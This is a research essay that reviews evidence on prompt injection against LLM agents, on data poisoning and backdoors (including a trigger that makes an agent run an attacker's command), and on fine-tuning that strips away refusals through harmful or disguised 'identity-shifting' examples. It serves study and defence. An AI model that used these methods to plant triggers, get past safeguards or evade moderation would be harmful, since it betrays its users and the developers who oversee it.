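Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, gave the same diagnosis in a June 2026 talk. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that no existing agentic system was secure against these attacks.

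A filter for prompts also faces a problem that a filter for SQL does not, because whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction can depend on what the owner wants. If the owner of the mail assistant says "do whatever Anna asks in her last message", the instructions in Anna's email become legitimate. If the owner asks only for a summary of the same email, the assistant should ignore those instructions. A filter that reads only the email cannot distinguish the two cases. It would also need the owner's request as input, and would have to interpret it correctly.

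Discarding all suspicious input does not solve the problem, because a tampered invoice may still contain the amount that the owner asked about. He et al. point out that a model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the user's request, while an agent under indirect injection has to ignore the planted instruction and keep using the data around it.

### Results from system cards

The NCSC's argument shows that there is no guarantee against prompt injection, but not how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model and the test. Some of the most detailed figures come from system cards, in which developers report tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards separate results by setting and number of attempts.

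VentureBeat describes the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, gives figures from the card for Claude Fable 5, released in June. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, covers the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
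| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
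| Claude Mythos Preview | Benchmark of 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |

Whether an injection succeeds depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding environment, but most attacks through the graphical interface eventually succeeded. A single injection rate for a model therefore means little. Comparing rows can also mislead. Opus 4.8 is the later model but has the higher coding figure, probably because its test used stronger attacks.

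Results on a fixed benchmark are a better guide to progress. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the 19-scenario test on several models. About 18 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6, about 14 per cent against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1 per cent against Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, calls that model its most robust yet on the external test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model.

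Much of this difference comes from a change in the weights, since the models differ but the benchmark is the same. That fits the NCSC's diagnosis better than the filtering view, because it means the weakness was at least partly in the model. It also shows that developers can greatly reduce the weakness without the separation that a parameterised query provides. However, the tests of Fable 5.1 included a fallback that users get in Anthropic's products, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer when a classifier blocks a request. Those results therefore reflect a combination of models and checks, so they can't be attributed to one set of weights.

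Resisting injection is a different ability from refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Yet in tests as a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and Anthropic says it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These results support treating injection and jailbreaking separately, since a developer who measures only one can miss a decline in the other.

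All these figures concern one company's models, and other developers' models may do better or worse.

### What a one per cent success rate means

A success rate of one per cent sounds low, but an attacker can often try again at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. Even with a success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt, the attacker has a chance of nearly 10 per cent over 100 attempts.

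The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same each time, but real attempts against one target often are not independent. At 17.8 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts that the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 would reach 78.6 per cent after about eight attempts. In Anthropic's test it took 200, probably because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries.

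Suppose an assistant faces 100 kinds of task, and a certain attack always succeeds on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is one per cent, and an attacker who repeats the attack 100 times on a randomly chosen task still has only a one per cent chance of success. If each attempt instead had a one per cent chance on every task, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time. Whenever the success rate p varies between tasks but stays fixed for each, applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to the average rate overestimates the chance that n repeated attempts will succeed.

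However, an attacker who learns from failures can raise the success rate p with each attempt, and one who can choose the task will choose the most vulnerable one. An attacker who does not care who the victim is has little need to try the same person twice. Sending the same message to 10,000 mailboxes at a success rate of one per cent yields 100 victims on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. A low success rate therefore protects an individual mailbox owner much better than a large population of owners.

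### Training models to resist injection

Prompt injection is a risk in the input, but developers reduce its success rate partly by changing the model's weights through adversarial training. They attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked. The aim is to find new weights θ′ such that f_θ′(c′), the output for a context c′ that contains an attack, is close to f_θ(c), the original model's output for the clean context c. The agent then does what it would have done without the planted text.

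He and colleagues compare two ways of doing it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the original model does in a clean context and trains the model to take the same actions when the context contains an attack. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task itself and receives a reward

r = T × (1 − H)

where T is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and H is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. It earns the reward only by doing the first and not the second. An agent that gives up halfway scores 0, the same as one that an attacker has hijacked, so the reward does not indicate which mistake it made.

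The attacks used for training usually come from another model. A developer rewards this attacking model whenever one of its injections works, and keeps the successful ones. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more successful attacks produces a safer agent. They ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks against two small models, Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion weights) and Llama-8B (about 8 billion). Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

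They then trained copies of each model on each collection and attacked the trained copies in three new ways, using 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The table gives the worst of the three results for each agent. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
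| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) accurately summarises the result: agents trained on the larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The tests compared agents trained on two collections, so they do not show that training made an agent worse than no training. Only one of the four differences is large, and the other three amount to one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. As Zorz notes, simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against an unprotected Qwen3-4B,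 so the percentages measure known weak spots and not ordinary use.

The collections also came from different tools, so they differ in more than size. He and colleagues think variety is the important difference. An attacking model that finds one working trick, such as announcing that the user's task is already complete, can keep earning rewards by rewording it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not method.

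To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack, then reduced the descriptions to a set of basic techniques. They scored from 0 to 1 how well that set explained attacks from other sources. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early rounds. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gave an extra reward for successful attacks that the known techniques did not explain, and its score rose to about 0.60. The exact values are uncertain because another language model did the scoring, but the pattern fits the explanation.

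Alternatively, an agent may be safer simply because it does less. The most frequently hijacked agent in the table, Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, also kept more of its ability than the other trained Qwen3-4B agents, completing 60.82 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 61.86 per cent before training. Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama-8B's completion rate from 40.21 per cent to about 16 per cent, which gives an attacker less to redirect. A cleaner experiment would train the same model on random samples of different sizes from a single collection, then on samples of equal size with more or fewer techniques.

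He and colleagues got a better combination of task completion and resistance to attack from PIPETTE, which also trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. According to Zorz, the resulting Qwen3-4B agent completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the untrained one. Attackers who revise their text in response to a defence generally do better than those who use fixed wording. Prewritten attacks on the trained agent succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average, while attacks rewritten over about 250 rounds succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

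This is good evidence both that training can teach a general resistance and that the resistance is incomplete. A parameterised query, by contrast, protects against SQL injection just as well after an attacker has tried 250 versions of a name.

### Signs of injection inside the model

The NCSC claims that an LLM makes no distinction between data and instructions. This is true of the form of the input, but less clearly true of what a trained model computes from it. In August 2026, Dong and colleagues looked for traces of injection in the hidden states of eight models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model layer produces while processing a token.

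For each step in a large set of agent runs, researchers recorded whether the latest tool result contained an injected attack. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's hidden state by a learned coefficient and adds the results into a score. They took the hidden state before the model wrote the first token of its reply, so the probe could not simply detect that the agent was already misbehaving.

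A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen step with an attack a higher score than a randomly chosen step without one. Guessing gives 0.5. On tasks, attacks and instructions absent from the probes' training data, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. The signal was also present in two models before their instruction and safety training, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945.

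These same models still followed injected instructions. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", meaning that the hidden states carry information about an attack but the model does not reliably use it in choosing an action. To try to close the gap, they had the application start the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injection whenever the probe's score was high. In difficult test settings, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 34.6 per cent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

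The finding partly supports both views. It suggests that hostile input may be detectable, although the detector uses the model's internal state and not the text alone. It also locates the failure more precisely in the model, where information that would help to avoid the attack is present but has too little influence on the output. If that is right, at least part of the weakness comes from training and is not an unavoidable result of having one stream of tokens.

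The probes still do not guarantee protection against injection. What they detect varies by model, and some seem to track the risk of injection directly while others track cues such as a tool result that appears to contain malicious instructions. The researchers also rewrote injections until they hijacked two of the models, and the probes still detected nearly all of them, with scores of 0.999 and 0.992. But these injections were rewritten to defeat the agent, and an attacker who knew about the probe would try to evade it as well.

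False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. In the strict test on one of the larger models, about a quarter of the steps contained an attack, but in a real mailbox the share may be tiny. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 is an attack. It will raise about 500 false alarms for each real attack, which would make it useless for deleting mail. A false alarm does much less harm if, as in this defence, it leads only to some extra reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that their method preserved ordinary performance better than the alternatives they tested.

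### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build an equivalent of the parameterised query for LLMs. A convincing demonstration would be a model that takes instructions and data through separate channels, with a proof or an enforced mechanism to show that the data cannot change which actions the model is allowed to choose. The model would also have to remain useful. An assistant that can never act on the contents of an email is easy to secure, but it cannot carry out a user's request to do what Anna asks in her email. Building a secure and useful model would refute the claim that LLMs are inherently confusable, while repeated failure would make the claim more credible without proving it.

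People who expect filtering and training to be sufficient should be able to show that attacks remain rare when the attacker knows the defence, has hundreds of attempts and works on tasks unlike those used in training. The useful figure is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once, reported for several numbers of attempts and for models from several developers. If that share stays close to zero as attempts increase, prompt injection will have become a manageable fault, even without a guarantee that every attack will fail. If it keeps rising, as it did for Opus 4.6, low single-attempt rates mainly reflect how few attempts the testers made.

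On the evidence so far, the NCSC is right about the missing guarantee, and the fault is better described as the model's than the input's. The stronger suggestion that little can be done inside the model looks too pessimistic after the improvements of 2026. Injection is still an input-level risk, because the attacker needs to change only the context. But the application's developer cannot fully fix a fault in the model, and so has to limit what a hijacked model can reach when an attack succeeds.

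## How much bad data it takes to poison a model, and whether screening finds it

Unlike prompt injection, data poisoning changes the model's weights θ, through planted training examples. How much a developer should worry about it depends largely on two disputed points. The first is whether an attacker must plant a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of examples. As the training data grows, a fixed share soon becomes more text than anyone could plant, but planting a fixed number of examples remains feasible. The second is whether the developer can find the planted examples before training on them.

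### How planted examples change the weights

Training assigns each example a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted it. For a context c followed by the text y, the loss is −log P_θ(y | c). It is near zero if the model gave y a probability close to 1, and large if the model gave y a very low probability. The total is a sum over two groups:

L(θ) = Σ_clean −log P_θ(y | c) + Σ_poisoned −log P_θ(y | c)

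The training software takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the batch's loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It handles clean and poisoned examples in exactly the same way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss as a weighted average, where ε is the poisoned share of the data:

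L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poisoned(θ)

The second term can matter even when ε is one in a million, because its effect also depends on whether the first term opposes it. Suppose every poisoned example contains a rare phrase followed by nonsense. Clean examples do not contain the phrase, so L_clean hardly depends on what the model writes after it. A change in the weights that produces nonsense after the phrase, and alters little else, lowers the poisoned loss while barely raising the clean loss. Training on each poisoned example moves the weights towards that change, and few clean examples reverse it.

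For the same reason, ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Its scores on eight standard ability tests were within one percentage point of the original model's.

### Backdoors, bias and loss of quality

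The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes poisoning that plants a backdoor from poisoning that lowers a model's performance in general. A bias that needs no trigger but affects only one subject falls between the two, as when planted text leads a model to favour one car maker over another.

When poisoned examples have no trigger to distinguish them from clean ones, the two sets can push the same predictions in different directions. Halder and colleagues studied how much this reduces a model's general quality, measured by perplexity, which expresses the model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens. At the weights that minimise the clean loss, a small move in any direction raises that loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Poison moves the weights a distance roughly proportional to the amount of poison,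 ε. In theory, the damage is therefore proportional to ε², so reducing the poison to a tenth should reduce the damage to a hundredth.

In training runs by Halder and colleagues, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ C εᵃ, where ε is the share of poisoned data. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language data. Whether or not they are right, the share of poisoned data is a sensible measure of risk when the harm is a general loss of quality, but its use for backdoors and biases is disputed.

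### Share or number

Earlier experiments on pre-training had assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly and colleagues instead used a fixed number of poisoned documents, either 100, 250 or 500, scattered at random through the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, got either half or twice that amount. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

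With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size: the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion:

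420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0035 per cent

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. If poisoning took 0.1 per cent of the training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of different sizes, in which the poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They then fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

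success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact form is uncertain because other formulas could fit the same points, but any good fit would have to show that the amount of clean data had little effect.

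In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an older study often cited on the same question, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent were poisoned. Because every dataset was the same size, the share and the number of poisoned examples always rose together, so the results cannot show which of the two matters. Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data when it taught compliance with harmful requests or hostility to one politician. The trend for a backdoor that inserted flaws into code was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and in the Gemma 2 series the larger models were probably less susceptible.

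For broad bias, there is some evidence in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text with planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, and measured how far the models' preferences shifted. Each model saw about 40 tokens per weight, so it is possible to estimate the number of poisoned tokens and compare models that saw similar numbers at very different shares:

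| Model size (weights) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (estimate) | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

A tenfold difference in the share of poisoned data made little difference to the result in the first pair and some difference in the second. The share alone is a poor predictor, since at 0.001 per cent the smallest model shifted by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. The number of poisoned tokens is a better predictor, though the models' sizes also differ and may affect the result.

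### A more harmful backdoor

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, but the result is mostly a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to create an agent that runs an attacker's program on its user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then put them through clean fine-tuning, safety training and practice at using a command line.

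The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's everyday work without further action by the attacker. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt.

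| Model size (weights) | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The form of the poisoned data mattered even more than the size of the model. These figures come from prose documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When the poisoned data consisted of sample conversations showing the behaviour, success with the file-path trigger in the largest model fell to 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief.

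This may also explain an apparent conflict with Graf and colleagues, who found that the effects of poisoning persisted less in larger models. In their model of 1.3 billion weights, with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the bias fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 after instruction training. They planted questions with answers, which are closer to the sample conversations whose effects faded than to the statements of fact whose effects lasted. The two studies also measured different things, so confirming the explanation would require an experiment that uses both kinds of text for both aims.

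Hu and colleagues kept the size of their corpus fixed, so their results do not settle whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They do show that a small number is much less effective when the behaviour is more complicated and has to survive later training. In a single run with the rare string, they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is slightly more poisoned text than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish, but the attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of prompts.

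For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples is therefore a better measure than their share of the training data, and a developer can't rely on a huge corpus to dilute them. The number needed for a dangerous backdoor is still uncertain. The most useful experiment would keep the poisoned documents for such a backdoor fixed while increasing the clean corpus tenfold and then a hundredfold, using models with more than 13 billion parameters and full safety training at the end. The attack's success rate should fall sharply as the corpus grows if share is what matters, and hardly change if number is.

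### What ordinary filtering removes

Planted text has to reach the training set before it can do anything. Developers already discard most of what they collect from the web, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated this on stored copies of pages without posting anything. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality:

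0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would have to post roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Automated software could feasibly do this, though it would be a lot of work for a person. The estimate is based on one openly published set of filters and does not account for the spam defences that many websites run.

These filters, which weren't designed to detect poison, removed planted comments mainly because they remove nearly everything. They passed 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 per cent of pages with planted ones. A filter designed to detect poison could do better. It would make an attack harder without ruling it out, and its value would depend on how much the attacker can post. If it caught 99 per cent of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive would have to get 25,000 as far as the filter. If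 it caught 99.9 per cent, the attacker would need 250,000.

### Examples that are harmless until mixed

The calculation assumes that a filter can recognise a poisoned example by reading it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a screen and still misalign a model, making it act against its developer's intentions. A cautious developer might therefore also train a small test model on each suspicious batch to see what it learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) found that this test can also fail.

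Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights:

1. They told one copy of the model to answer everything in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists. It went on answering Michael in English.
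3. They fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered in German to 72.0 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

Longer training did not cause the German replies. When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on only the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0 per cent of replies. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of replies containing German peaked at 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent of the lists poisoned, and fell to zero with all of them poisoned.

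Their explanation is that the poisoned lists don't show whether Michael's name or the number task causes the German. The two always appear together, so training can link German to either. It favours the task because the task takes up much more of each example. When Michael asks an ordinary question, his name appears without the task, and the model answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without any trace of the German-speaking model, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

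A simple statistical model makes this precise. If L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present,

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. In this formula, c is not the context. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76. The formula does not cover everything, since a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

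The effect appeared in other settings as well:

| What the poisoned examples taught | Rate with poison alone | Rate with clean examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, from number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading marked digits as a 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

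The third row matters most for safety and shows the smallest change. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time, and the figures for the trained models are each run's peak. The trigger in this row was a system prompt that told the model to focus only on passing the test. With an ordinary system prompt, training on data mixed with clean examples caused no such rise.

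This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made almost no difference. But for every harmful request with the trigger, their fine-tuning sets already included a refused harmful request without it. Clarke and colleagues had to add that contrast, and its presence from the start may be why more clean data changed so little for Souly and colleagues.

A developer therefore has to test the mixture that the final model will train on, not only each batch as it arrives. Removing the trigger also worked when Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples: the German disappeared in all nine versions they tried. A developer who does not know the trigger could still strip out names, templates and tags that identify where each example came from, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested that. They also used small models and mostly trained adapters, so the size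 of the effect in a large model's full training is unknown.

### An alert checker that missed one user's alerts

A team can also install a model that has already been poisoned. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that uses an LLM to sort alerts, which are automatic warnings of suspicious activity on a computer. The team finds a fine-tuned version of its model that scores better on a benchmark, and installs it. Mistakes in sorting are serious because an alert closed at the first check may get no further review (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026).

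Karlsen and Eilertsen built such a model from 1,000 invented alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, all labelled harmless, and held back a tenth of the combined data for testing. They used a separate set of 100 malicious alerts about Alice to test whether the model would label them harmless.

| Model | Accuracy on general alerts | Share of Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
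|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a model can look like a great improvement and still ignore every attack through one account, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. About 85 per cent of the alerts were harmless, so a model that called every alert harmless would have scored about as well as the poisoned ones. Qwen3 4B's accuracy was 17.3 per cent before fine-tuning and 82.7 per cent after poisoning. These figures add up to exactly 100, as one would expect if the first model called every alert malicious and the second called every alert harmless. The paper gives no figures for malicious alerts about other users, which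 would show whether the poisoned models missed only the attacks through Alice's account.

The warning against relying on one accuracy score still holds, and is stronger if the poisoned models were dismissing every alert. A team could protect itself by testing malicious alerts separately, and by swapping the user names in them to see whether the verdict changes. It may also have little reason to use a stranger's fine-tuned model, since the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 96 of 100 alerts correctly in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), though on a different set with equal numbers of real and false alarms.

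### Provenance and later checks

Anyone reading the alert checker's training data could have noticed 100 obvious attacks on one account, all marked harmless, but the team in the scenario had only the model's weights. Provenance records, which show where each example came from and who could have altered it, help with or without access to the data. A developer can use them to trace a suspicious behaviour back to its source, and a customer can refuse a model whose history nobody can document.

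For web text, Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions. These measures address text planted on other people's websites, but do less against attackers who publish poisoned documents on their own sites. Strict rules about sources would also discard a lot of useful writing. Another option is to have a language model rewrite the training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed unnatural material such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

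A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Souly and colleagues describe methods that search inputs for odd strings, try to reconstruct the trigger, or compare a suspect model's internal patterns with those of clean models. The search for odd strings would miss the file-path trigger, which looks ordinary. Further training can also weaken a backdoor. In one of their tests, about 100 corrective examples brought the success rate of a German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 per cent. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour by showing German questions answered in English, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted cannot choose such examples.

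Checks by the companies that host fine-tuning catch some poisoned models and miss others. In tests by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation blocked GPT-4o mini after it had trained on the politically slanted answers, but allowed GPT-4o, which had learned a nearly maximal bias from the same data.

A fair trial of screening would have one team plant several kinds of poison in a realistic corpus while another team tried to remove it without knowing the triggers or the aims. The attackers could revise their text after seeing what the filter caught. The testers would then train a model on the remaining data and check whether the backdoors appeared and how much ability the model lost because the filter removed good data. If the backdoors fail to appear across repeated rounds, screening works well enough to rely on. A high catch rate alone would not be enough evidence, since a filter that catches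 99.975 per cent of a million poisoned documents still misses 250, which could be enough to poison a model.

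## Whether fine-tuning misuse is an attack or a permitted use

A data poisoner adds harmful examples to someone else's training run. In fine-tuning misuse, the person running the training has permission to do so and looks to the provider like an ordinary paying customer. That customer can set ε, the harmful share of the data, to 1, which leaves no clean examples to counteract the harmful ones' effect on the weights.

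NIST's taxonomy lists fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals as an attack. That classification fits a customer who deliberately breaks the provider's rules, but it fits less well when a company trains a model in good faith and makes it less safe. This can happen with narrow, flawed data or with harmless data.

### Deliberate removal of safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that it took little effort to remove the safeguards from two models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had published.

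To measure the effect, the researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama on ten examples took only five updates to the weights.

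None of the training examples appeared in the test, and ten examples are far too few to teach a model to carry out 330 other requests. Most of the ability must already have been in the weights, with safety training holding it back. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by the same researchers, reaches the same conclusion.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contained nothing toxic but taught the model to answer as a character that puts obedience first. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3 per cent. The original and fine-tuned models received the same system prompt in the test, so the difference came from θ, not c. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten examples, so an attacker can make harmful training data look innocent.

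### Safety loss from harmless data

In the same study, the researchers also considered customers with no bad intentions by fine-tuning the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of instructions and answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images.

| Training data | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
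| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

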